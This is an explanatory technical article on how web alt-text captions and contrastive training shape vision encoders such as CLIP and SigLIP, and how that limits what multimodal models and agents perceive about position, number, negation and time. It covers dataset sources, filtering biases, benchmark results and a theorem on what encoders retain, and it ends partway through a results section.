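# What vision encoders learn from web captions and pass on to multimodal agents

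## How an image reaches a language model

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that another network can take as input. Multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, usually receive images through a vision encoder. Many of these encoders learned from hundreds of millions of web images or more, each paired with text that somebody had put beside it. Much of that text is alt text, the description in a page's code that a browser shows or reads aloud when a visitor does not see the image. The writers' choices about what to mention and what to leave out can affect what the encoder learns, and therefore the multimodal models and agents that use it. A multimodal agent is a multimodal model that chooses actions, such as clicks or robot movements, based on what an image shows. Developers usually train the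 language model further on instructions and preferences before release. The main question is whether that later training can correct for something the encoder never represented.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated LLaVA-1.5 on a photograph of a man ironing clothes at the back of a yellow vehicle in a city street. When asked the colour of the man's shirt, the model answered "Yellow". It also called the scene unusual, because people tend to iron indoors. Its answers were inconsistent about where the man stood, with one placing him on the back of a moving car and another on a folding table.

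The language model that produced these answers received 576 vectors instead of the photograph. A separate network had computed them without access to the question. The answers alone don't show whether the vectors lack information about what the man is standing on or whether they contain it and the language model used it poorly. If the information is missing, rewording the question won't recover it.

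In an agent, the same gap leads to a wrong action. Kimi (2026), the model team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes its K3 model building games by alternating between code and live screenshots. Each screenshot goes through the same steps as the ironing photograph. K3 can fix a button that covers its own label only if the vectors preserve the overlap or the code shows it.

### From patches to words

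LLaVA-1.5 is old for this field, but its parts are simple and most later models keep some version of them. Its encoder is the 336-by-336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, an OpenAI network with about 300 million parameters. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (the 14 in its name), which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is 588 numbers. A linear layer (a set of learned weighted sums) turns these into one vector, and the encoder adds a code for the patch's position.

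The patch vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, every vector takes in information from the other patches through attention, a learned weighting of how relevant each patch is to the one being updated. A vector that at first represented a square of yellow paint can come to encode that the paint belongs to a car.

The encoder outputs one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. In CLIP, the whole-image vector is the summary token, an extra vector that gathers information from across the image as it passes through the layers. SigLIP, Google's later relative of CLIP, gets its single vector by pooling the patches at the end. Contrastive training works on this single vector, pulling an image and its own caption together in vector space and pushing other pairings apart. The other 576 vectors, one for each square, are the patch tokens. *Imp* (2024), a paper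 on small multimodal models for phones, describes LLaVA-1.5 as sending these to the language model.

So the language model does not receive the summary vector that training compared with captions, and a test of that vector is only an indirect test of what gets through. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well an encoder would work with a given language model without training the pair. Their score uses a set of captioned images to measure whether images that are neighbours in the encoder's space have captions that are neighbours in the language model's space. With one pooled vector per image, the rank correlation between this score and actual performance averaged 0.194. Comparing images patch by patch raised it to 0.548. But much of the information that seemed to be missing from the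 single vector had only been masked by a few dominant directions. When the vectors were first rescaled to reduce the influence of those directions, the correlation rose to 0.782 for the single vector and 0.850 for the patches.

The connector, a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, then converts each patch token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. It has no access to the pixels, so it can transform what the encoder computed but cannot add image details that the encoder left out. The converted vectors join the vectors for the words of the question in one sequence. The language model (Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters) uses that sequence to generate its answer one token at a time, where each token is a word or piece of a word.

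### Frozen and trained parts

Liu and colleagues started with a ready-made encoder and language model and trained the combination in two stages. They first trained only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of questions, instructions and conversations. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, meaning its weights did not change. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) explains that the encoder is frozen for stability and to avoid fitting it too closely to the first tasks it is trained on. This approach also takes little computation, with the two stages taking about 26 hours on eight graphics processors.

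The consequence is easy to write down. Let $f(x)$ be the encoder's output for an image $x$, and $g$ the connector. The language model assigns an answer $a$ to a question $q$ the probability

$$p(a \mid g(f(x)),\, q).$$

Training changes $g$ and $p$ but not $f$. If two images $x$ and $x'$ have $f(x) = f(x')$, the model gives both the same answers with the same probabilities, no matter how long $g$ and $p$ are trained. Exact equality is rare, though. Far more often, two images get slightly different vectors, and whether the connector and the language model learn to use the difference is an empirical question.

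The original LLaVA tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of such questions in its training data. When they added questions with short answers and a prompt specifying the answer format, the score on MME, a perception test made of yes-or-no questions, rose from 809.6 to 1323.8 with the same encoder at the same resolution. Much of the information must already have been in the image vectors, but the language model had not learned to report it.

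When the researchers raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels, by cutting the picture into tiles and running the encoder on each, the model invented noticeably fewer things in its descriptions. They infer from this drop that training descriptions sometimes mention details too small for the model to make out, and that with enough of these the model learns to make details up. They didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, training the language model on better descriptions can make it invent more when the encoder's vectors don't carry the details mentioned.

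### What "implicit values" means

An encoder's implicit values are the distinctions, associations and defaults built into its features. Distinctions are differences between images that also appear as differences between their vectors. If the iron moves from the man's right hand to his left, the vectors may change a lot or hardly at all. Training determines how much they change by rewarding some differences and ignoring others.

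CLIP and similar models place images and texts in one space, where distance shows how closely they are associated. A researcher can therefore measure whether the ironing photograph lies closer to "laundry" or to "stunt", and whether the answer changes when a woman holds the iron. A model has an association bias if images of one group are systematically nearer to certain words than images of another group are.

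A default is the version of a thing that the encoder's features place closest to the plain word for it. People usually iron indoors, so captions rarely mention the setting, and the word "ironing" may end up close to images of living rooms even if no caption mentions one. Defaults are the hardest of these to attribute to the encoder. LLaVA-1.5's output that people usually iron indoors could come entirely from the text used to train Vicuna, its language model. Such outputs from a finished model are weak evidence about its encoder unless someone tests the encoder separately.

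Here, an encoder's "values" are the choices built into it about which differences between images matter. A road map that marks petrol stations and omits footpaths similarly reflects what its makers thought drivers needed. The term does not imply goals, since an encoder maps pixels to vectors without weighing outcomes or steering towards any. When the encoder is frozen, every model built on top of it starts from those choices.

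### Which encoders current models use

How much of this applies to the models of late 2026 depends on how many still use encoders trained on captions. These remain the strongest encoders that developers can download and plug in. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues paired 70 encoders with three small language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained all 210 combinations by the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with the encoder frozen, and averaged the results on 11 benchmarks. Versions of SigLIP 2, the current generation of SigLIP, took the top 11 places, and encoders trained with language took all of the top 46. SigLIP 2 ranked first with Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, but MetaCLIP 2, Meta's reworking of CLIP, ranked first with SmolLM2.

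The table shows four of the encoders, each paired with the same language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. TextVQA tests reading text in photographs, and POPE tests whether the model reports objects that are not in the image.

| Encoder (input width in pixels) | Learned from | Average of 11 | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 So400m/16 (512) | images and text | 54.97 | 47.79 | 84.91 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 (256) | images and text | 50.76 | 38.19 | 89.32 |
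| CLIP ViT-L/14 (224) | images and text | 49.76 | 32.56 | 89.18 |
| Pixio ViT-L/16 | images only | 45.95 | 11.23 | 90.08 |

Pixio, which learns by reconstructing images and uses no captions, keeps up with caption-trained encoders on recognizing objects but does far worse on reading text. TextVQA alone accounts for about half of the gap between its average score and that of the SigLIP 2 encoder of the same size. The caption-trained encoders do lead, but on fewer kinds of task than the ranking suggests. The pool was also weighted toward them, with 43 of the 70 encoders trained on language. The training recipe may have favored them too, since the connector has less to do when a frozen encoder already matches text.

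*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (September 2026) provides some evidence that SigLIP 2 is used in practice. Its baseline is a SigLIP 2 encoder of roughly 400 million parameters, a size chosen as typical of recent advanced models. The encoder starts from its caption-trained weights and continues training with the language model. This arrangement lies between LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder stays frozen, and an encoder that was never trained to match images with captions.

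Kimi K3, from July 2026, belongs to the last kind. Its model card lists an encoder called MoonViT-V2 with 401 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth of the model's 2.8 trillion. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a third-party card for the encoder extracted from K3's published weights, describes it as randomly initialised and trained jointly with the language model to predict the next token. Moonshot's earlier MoonViT-SO-400M started from SigLIP. Two digests of Moonshot's technical report, arxiviq's *Kimi K3* and the notes *Kimi K3* by Diogenes and Oratis, agree on this and give training stability as the reason. Diogenes and Oratis sensibly caution that a result at this scale, with a full multimodal corpus, may not carry over to people fine-tuning small models. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) also cites Moonshot's work as an example of recent models that skip separate encoder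 pretraining.

K3 otherwise processes images in the usual way. Its patches are again 14 pixels wide, though it accepts images up to about 3,584 pixels a side. It merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token, and a small connector passes the tokens to the language model.

When developers describe training as "native" or "early fusion", they are referring to when image tokens enter the language model's training. The terms don't indicate whether the model has a vision encoder or where that encoder's weights came from. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, credits Qwen3.5's results partly to early fusion on multimodal tokens, and the model does have a vision encoder. ConfamNode's *Qwen3.5 9B quantized.w4a16*, a card for a compressed copy of the 9-billion-parameter version, lists the encoder among the parts left uncompressed. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on Moonshot's previous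 model, argues for training on images and text jointly instead of adding images late, but arxiviq reports that K2.5's encoder, MoonViT-3D, was initialised from SigLIP.

The abstract of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both improved vision encoders and a 12-billion-parameter model that takes in raw image patches. Google DeepMind calls this model, Gemma 4 12B Unified, encoder-free. Gemma 3 used a SigLIP encoder. The larger Gemma 4 models use an encoder with a different design, but we can't tell from the design whether captions shaped its weights.

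*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) shows that an encoder-free front end can be very simple. In its models, a single linear layer turns each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into a vector, position codes mark where the patch was, and the language model's own layers do everything else that an encoder would do. This leaves no separate component to freeze, so the formula above no longer has a fixed $f$.

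All of these models are open-weight, so anyone can inspect their files. They support the view that caption-trained encoders are still a common starting point but no longer a necessary one, even for a very large model. They don't establish what percentage of models start from such encoders, and they give no basis for guessing what closed models such as Claude or GPT use.

A model without a caption-trained encoder can still learn from captions. AI4Industry lists captions first among K3's pretraining data, ahead of documents, video, web pages and computer-aided designs. The encoder-free models in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* learned partly from CC3M and CC12M, two large collections of captioned web images. Their training loss counted only text tokens, so training rewarded the models for picking up an image feature only if it helped predict the text.

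## What web captions say and leave out

Training on web captions does little to teach a model anything the captions omit. These captions come mainly from alt text, which people write for blind readers, search engines and customers. What they mention depends on who they are writing for.

### Who writes alt text, and why

Alt text exists to make images accessible, chiefly to blind and low-vision people, but many site owners neglect it. WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, checked the home pages of the million most popular websites and found that 18.5% of their images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had text of doubtful use, such as "image", "blank", a file name or a repeat of the words beside it. According to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026), the share of images without alt text has since fallen slightly. Alt text is much rarer on social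 media. *MCM-DPO* (2025), a paper on generating alt text automatically, cites an estimate that people write it for about 2% of images there. The paper's own search of 22 million Pinterest posts found only about 150,000 with alt text.

Site owners also write alt text to help people find their pages. Google's guide for them calls it the most important attribute for giving information about an image, and recommends keywords that suit the page. The guide rates "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" above "puppy", and warns that a long string of dog-related keywords may get the site treated as spam. The preferred description is also good for a blind reader. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Describes Importance Of Page Image Is Embedded On For SEO* quotes advice that "photo of a beach" is poor alt text because it wastes the chance to give context. A hotel that follows this advice will include its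 name, even though "photo of a beach" is more useful for training a network to recognize beaches.

Sellers' captions name the product, as in "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". This example comes from *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that the German non-profit LAION collected from the web. News-style alt text names people and events. A sample in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of multimodal models, identifies the singer Justin Timberlake, the festival, the date and the town, but doesn't describe how the scene looks. The makers of CC3M replaced many such details with general terms.

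Stock-photo agencies write captions that describe what a picture buyer might search for. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), a comparison of training datasets, includes a caption about a man weighing bananas that ends "close-up view with no face stock images". The caption probably mentions the missing face because some buyers need pictures in which nobody is identifiable. Some alt text is generated automatically. Buschek and Thorp report that SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, seems to fill it in with text from the slides.

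### Descriptions and captions

Machine-learning researchers call all of these texts captions. Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) separate them by purpose in *Concadia*. A description replaces an image for someone who can't see it, while a caption appears beside an image and adds information. In their example, a photograph in Wikipedia's article on bananas has the alt text "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas". Its caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main variety sold on the world market. The alt text could help a model learn what a grocery store or a bunch looks like. The caption could teach it to associate this kind of fruit with the word "Cavendish", but would teach it nothing about the store.

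Kreiss and colleagues collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that had both a description (alt text) and a caption. Descriptions contained more adjectives and common nouns, with frequent phrases such as "white shirt" and "dark hair". Captions contained more proper nouns, such as "San Francisco". The two texts for an image resembled each other more than texts paired at random, so they share some content. The collection is cleaner than the web because the researchers removed file names and filler. It is also a small part of Wikipedia, where about 91% of images have a caption and only 6% have alt text.

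They class alt-text datasets such as CC3M as descriptions, because alt text is meant to replace the image. Buschek and Thorp argue that alt text mostly reflects what site owners want algorithms to see. Both can be right if a lot of alt text is meant to describe the image but says what a caption would, as with the sunglasses and the festival. How common that is depends partly on which sites the image-text pairs come from.

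### How much of it is commercial

Researchers have counted sources in several datasets, though none of the counts is complete. Buschek and Thorp found nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest in LAION-5B, about one in forty. Another 140 million (2.4%) came from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined LAION-2B-en, the English subset of 2.3 billion pairs, and traced about 6% of it to Shopify's image server. That is also about 140 million pairs, so either nearly all of Shopify's captions were classified as English or Buschek and Thorp's count covered only the English subset. About half of the captions in this subset are duplicates. "Front Cover" alone appears a million times, and other common ones describe products and website features.

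The big platforms account for only a small part of the data. In *ALLaVA* (2024), 469,000 images from LAION came from 122,000 domains, an average of fewer than four per domain. Classifying sites by type therefore tells us more than counting the largest ones. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) classified the sites behind about 400,000 pairs from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from which DataComp selects training data. Online shops were among the most common types, along with image servers, technology sites, personal blogs and education. *OmniCorpus* (2024) counted images from Common Crawl, the web archive behind both LAION and CommonPool, including images without alt text. Two blogging platforms, Blogspot and WordPress, together hosted over 10% of the images, and shopping sites also hosted a significant share.

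Commerce is clearly a major source of web captions. Buschek and Thorp infer from how the platforms work that people write captions largely for search engines and sales. This is plausible, but no one has measured it. The type of site doesn't show the writer's motive, since a blogger may be trying to rank higher in search results and a shop may describe a dress carefully for blind customers.

Shops also affect which images get into the data. Bai, Garg and colleagues (2024) gathered 15 million image-caption pairs from shopping sites for *Let's Go Shopping (LGS)* and found that the images focus on a foreground object and have simpler backgrounds than those in general datasets. If an image shows only one shoe on a white background, even a careful writer has no spatial relation between objects to describe.

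### Filtering by CLIP score

Dataset builders discard most of the pairs they collect, and a common way to choose is to use CLIP itself. The builders keep a pair if the cosine similarity of CLIP's image vector $u$ and text vector $v$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} \geq \tau.$$

For English text, LAION set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.28. Across all languages, its filtering reduced about 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion. DataComp's version keeps the top 30% of pairs, which puts $\tau$ at 0.243 for the larger CLIP model. Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising LAION's threshold by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset. The highest-scoring images tend to contain the words of their own alt text.

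Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs and compared how often different kinds of pair passed. Of the pairs with English text, 48% passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next type of site. Pairs from Western countries' sites generally passed more often than others, and some of this gap remained among pairs with English text. Captions containing words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. In 11,000 images with a single detected face, face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards.

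These labels are the software's guesses, and a lower pass rate doesn't show that CLIP rejected a pair because of the group it depicts. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on sites with good alt text. They call the pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups already scarce in the data lose a larger share of their examples. Their results by race don't fit this neatly, because faces that CLIP places nearest to those of Black people passed more often than faces it places nearest to those of white people. The white group made up two thirds of the images.

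The filtered datasets remain heavily Western. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) linked captions to places and averaged each region's share over the things the captions described. North America and Europe together averaged about 74% in Re-LAION2B-en, a re-release of LAION's English subset, and 73% in DataComp-1B. Africa averaged 3.7% in both.

The filter can only select for details that affect CLIP's vectors. If swapping "left" for "right" barely changes the text vector, a caption with the incorrect word passes about as easily as one with the correct word. CLIP-based scoring is still in use. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a paper on an image generator, uses such a score to decide whether to keep a web caption, have a model improve it or replace it with a synthetic one.

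### Reporting bias

Filtering web captions can't add information that their writers left out. People describing something tend to omit whatever is obvious or irrelevant to their purpose, which is known as reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that this bias leaves gaps in web captions that more captions of the same kind won't fill.

Their argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation follow a set of unstated maxims. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds to believe (quality), stay relevant, and express themselves clearly (manner). From these, Kamath and colleagues predict four omissions:

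- **Spatial relations.** People write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" gives more than the reader needs and leaves it unclear whose left is meant.
- **Time.** If a photograph shows a boy throwing a ball, it is too obvious to mention that the ball will fall afterwards.
- **Number.** Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers want more than "a group of cats".
- **Negation.** Nobody looking at a cat and a dog points out that there are no parrots.

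People do mention these things when a question makes them relevant. The stock caption with "no face" fits the theory well because it answers a question a buyer might ask.

To check the predictions, the researchers searched four collections of training text for keywords. Many matches are irrelevant (the "under" in "jeans under $25" doesn't describe position), so the researchers then read 100 matches for each type of language in each collection. The table gives their estimates of how much of the text contains each type. COCO pairs photographs with captions written by paid annotators. Molmo is an open model whose training data includes detailed descriptions that annotators spoke aloud.

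| Training text | Spatial (%) | Counting (%) | Negation (%) | Temporal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Colours are also easier to learn from few examples than a word like "before", because black shoes and a black horse share a visible property, while scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" do not.

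The true share of captions with spatial language is probably higher than 0.1%, because the search covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" and missed terms such as "behind" and "next to". The search for negation covered only "not" and "n't", so it missed "without" and the stock caption's "no face". The researchers did look for missed terms, and dropped "on" because nearly all its uses were phrases like "on sale". Even 0.1% of LAION-2B is more than two million captions. Tests of the models would have to show whether that is too few to learn from.

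### What models trained on these captions get wrong

Kamath and colleagues tested models on four sets of images. In the spatial test, each of 412 photographs shows two household objects, and the model chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". The counting test has 507 images, each showing two to ten objects. In the negation test, each of 800 images comes with four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of which is true. In the temporal test, the model must decide whether each of 200 images shows the moment before or after an event. The table shows some of the results as percentages correct.

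| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4 | 64.1 | 12.3 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
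| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

The researchers put human performance at 100% on all four tests. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained here on LAION, does little better than guessing on spatial and temporal questions. On negation it does worse than guessing because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four captions deny something visible in the image, so they match the image when "not" is ignored. Its counting score probably overstates its ability, since the counting images also came from LAION.

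The two LLaVA-1.5 models differ by 24 points on the spatial test even though they use the same frozen encoder, so the encoder's vectors must contain some information about position that the smaller model doesn't use. A contrastive model's failure on this kind of test therefore doesn't show that its patch tokens lack the information.

Several of the closed models, which date from 2024, scored above 90% on the spatial questions, where the images show two objects on a plain background. So did Qwen2-VL, whose weights are public. Negation was still hard, with a top score of 64.7%. The developers haven't disclosed their training data in full, so we can't tell whether better captions explain the high scores. We also can't tell from these results how the models of late 2026 would do.

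### More data of the same kind

Kamath and colleagues tested whether more LAION captions or larger models would reduce errors. They compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-caption pairs, for a total of 3, 13 or 34 billion examples including repeats. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, fell steeply as the models and datasets grew. Errors on the spatial and temporal tests didn't fall at all, and the error rate on negation fell very slightly, staying around 87%. Counting improved, but extrapolating the trend suggests that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

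Kamath and colleagues also tested a model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages, in case speakers of those languages mention different things. It did worse than the English-only model of the same size on three of the tests. On negation it scored 15.5%, compared with 11.5% for the English-only model, but this was still below chance. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things, but one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

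The scaling result is strong evidence about contrastive models trained on web captions, but it doesn't show that the captions are the cause, because all 32 models also share a training method. Kamath and colleagues note that when a caption does mention position or number, it usually also names the main objects, which are often enough to pick out the right image. Contrastive training then does little to make the model learn from the rest of the caption. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of how rarely captions mention position or number.

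### Asking people for what they leave out

If people omit these things only because nobody asked for them, they should include them when the instructions ask. Kamath and colleagues had online workers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. They lightly adapted three sets from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (Molmo's caption data), and wrote the fourth to ask for all four types of language.

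Negation appeared in 2% of the captions written with COCO's instructions and 52% of those written with the new ones. Temporal language rose from 2% to 44%, counting from 23% to 39%, and spatial language from 8% to 14%. PixMo's instructions produced more counting (43%) and spatial language (21%) than the new ones. The comparison with COCO exaggerates the effect on temporal language, because COCO's annotators were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. But the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions also produced almost none (0% and 1%), so COCO's rule doesn't explain the whole increase.

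People asked for longer captions wrote more of what they already tended to mention. When workers following COCO's instructions had to write at least 50 words instead of 8, spatial language and counting roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or temporal language.

The researchers couldn't afford to train a model from scratch on captions of the new kind, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. Most of the counting examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions, and the rest came from LLaVA-1.5's own training data. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% for a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA-1.5 data. The extra counting data therefore accounts for 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507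 images.

The gain was small, but training used only 26,000 examples. If it followed LLaVA-1.5's usual recipe, the encoder stayed frozen, and the improvement came from better use of vectors that already contained some information about number. The remaining errors could mean that the vectors contain little more of this information, or that the language model needed more examples to learn to use it.

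## How contrastive training turns captions into visual features

An encoder can learn details that captions omit, such as which object is on the left or how many cats there are, because the photographs still show them. Whether it does depends on its training objective. In contrastive training, a visual detail is useful only if it helps match images with their own captions.

### The matching task

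Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. At each training step, the networks process a batch of $N$ pairs and learn to match each caption to its image.

Let $u_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector for caption $j$, both scaled to length one. Their similarity, $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training adjusts both networks to lower the loss

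$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/T}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/T}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, so the minus sign makes the loss positive whenever the model gives a correct match a probability below 1. Dividing by $2N$ averages the loss over all the images and captions. $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the model learns during training. The lower it is, the more a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

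*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP's loss, which treats every possible pairing of an image and a caption in a batch as a separate yes-or-no question about whether they match.

Both losses count every other caption in the batch as wrong for the image. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption "noisy and imperfect", and it fails when captions repeat, as they do in web data. The caption "Front Cover" is so common in LAION's English subset that a random batch of 32,000 pairs would include it about 14 times. The model can't tell 14 identical captions apart, so it can give the correct one a probability of at most 1 in 14. In the caption-to-image direction, CLIP's loss is lowest when all 14 cover images match the caption equally well. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states the general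 rule that images with similar descriptions should get similar features.

### What an uncaptioned detail costs

A small invented example shows how the loss can discourage a detail. Suppose a batch has only two pairs and the temperature is 0.1. One image is the photograph of the man ironing, with the caption "Man ironing on the back of a car". The other caption is "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch". The photograph's vector has a similarity of 0.9 with its own caption and 0.3 with the other. In the direction from image to caption, its loss is

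$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.1}}{e^{0.9/0.1}+e^{0.3/0.1}} = \log\left(1+e^{-6}\right) \approx 0.0025.$$

Neither caption mentions which hand holds the iron. The image vector has a fixed length, so if part of it represents the hand, less is left for the man, the ironing and the car. If this lowers the similarity with the correct caption to 0.7, the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.018, which is seven times its previous value, even though the vector now contains more information about the photograph. Training would adjust the encoder's weights to remove the detail.

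The penalty would usually be smaller than in this example. If the hand is encoded in a direction unrelated to either caption, the similarity with the wrong caption also shrinks, from 0.3 to about 0.23, and the loss rises to only 0.009. To cause such a drop, the hand would have to account for about 40% of the vector's squared length. At 1% of the squared length, the loss rises by about 3%. So the loss strongly discourages giving much of the vector to an uncaptioned detail, but it does little to remove a faint trace of one.

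A visual detail becomes useful for matching images with captions if the captions mention it. If one caption in a batch said "left hand" and another described a man ironing with his right, representing which hand was used would help the encoder tell them apart. Larger batches contain more of these close alternatives, so they might teach the encoder finer details. Zhai and colleagues found that SigLIP did best with batches of about 32,000 pairs and got worse at 307,000, but they measured object recognition and image-caption matching, which wouldn't reveal much about details that captions rarely mention.

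The loss also applies only to the summary vector, so the patch tokens may keep details that this vector drops. CLIP passes the summary vector through a learned linear projection before computing the loss.

### What an ideal encoder would keep

The example assumed a particular set of similarities. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about which information survives. In their model, an image depends on variables that words can describe, such as shape and colour, and on others that they treat as having no meaning, such as camera noise. Captions can fail to match images through selection bias, where they omit a variable, or perturbation bias, where they include it but sometimes get it wrong.

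The variables in the example are shape, size and colour. The captions never mention size, and they sometimes give the wrong colour. A photograph of a large black cat might therefore have the caption "A cat that is red color". According to the theorem, the best possible image and text vectors depend only on shape, the only variable that the captions always give correctly.

"Best possible" here means the lowest value of

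$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u-v\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(u)+H(v)\bigr),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of an image and its own caption. The first term is the average distance between them over all pairs. $H$ is entropy, which is higher when the vectors are spread more evenly over the available space. This objective therefore favours encoders that place each image close to its caption while keeping the vectors spread out.

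The proof is easiest to follow for one variable at a time:

- **Size.** At the minimum, every image vector equals the vector of its caption. The caption's vector can't depend on size, because the caption doesn't mention it. The image's vector therefore can't depend on size either, and a large cat gets the same vector as a small one of the same shape.
- **Colour.** A black cat's caption may say "black" or "red", and the image vector has to equal the caption's vector in both cases. The two captions must then have the same vector, so colour has no effect.
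- **Shape.** An encoder could also make the distance zero by giving every image and caption the same vector. The entropy term rules this out, and shape is the only variable left that can spread the vectors out.

The result for shape shows only that a small change in shape almost always changes the vector. Two very different shapes can still have the same vector. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the retained variables could be recovered completely, but Cai and colleagues have since corrected this and given a counterexample.

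The theorem describes the optimum for unlimited pairs, so adding more pairs with the same omissions doesn't change that optimum. This fits Kamath and colleagues' finding that more LAION pairs did not reduce spatial errors.

### How far the theorem applies

Real encoders differ from this ideal. CLIP's loss is not the objective in the theorem, and Cai and colleagues point out that the two may have different minima even with very large batches. Training also stops after a limited number of steps and may not reach a global minimum. Finally, the theorem assumes that the vectors have exactly as many dimensions as there are variables to keep, but real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, which leaves room for other information.

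The theorem also treats errors in an extreme way. Any chance of a wrong colour in a caption removes colour completely from the learned features, because the distance between image and caption has to be exactly zero. In practice, using colour would still reduce CLIP's loss if the colour were correct in 999 out of 1,000 captions. The theorem also assumes that every caption leaves out the same variables. Random omissions are common on the web, but Cai and colleagues leave them to future work.

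The experiments used finite training and versions of the contrastive loss, so they test whether the pattern holds outside the theorem's assumptions. One simulation used artificial "images" and "captions" generated from ten numerical variables. The captions omitted two of the variables, and two others had random noise added 75% of the time. After training, a small network tried to predict each variable from the image vectors. The table shows the share of each variable's variation that the network explained, where 1 is perfect prediction.

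| How captions treat the variable | Variables independent | Variables correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Often wrong | 0.00–0.01 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Omitted | 0.00 | about 0.64 |

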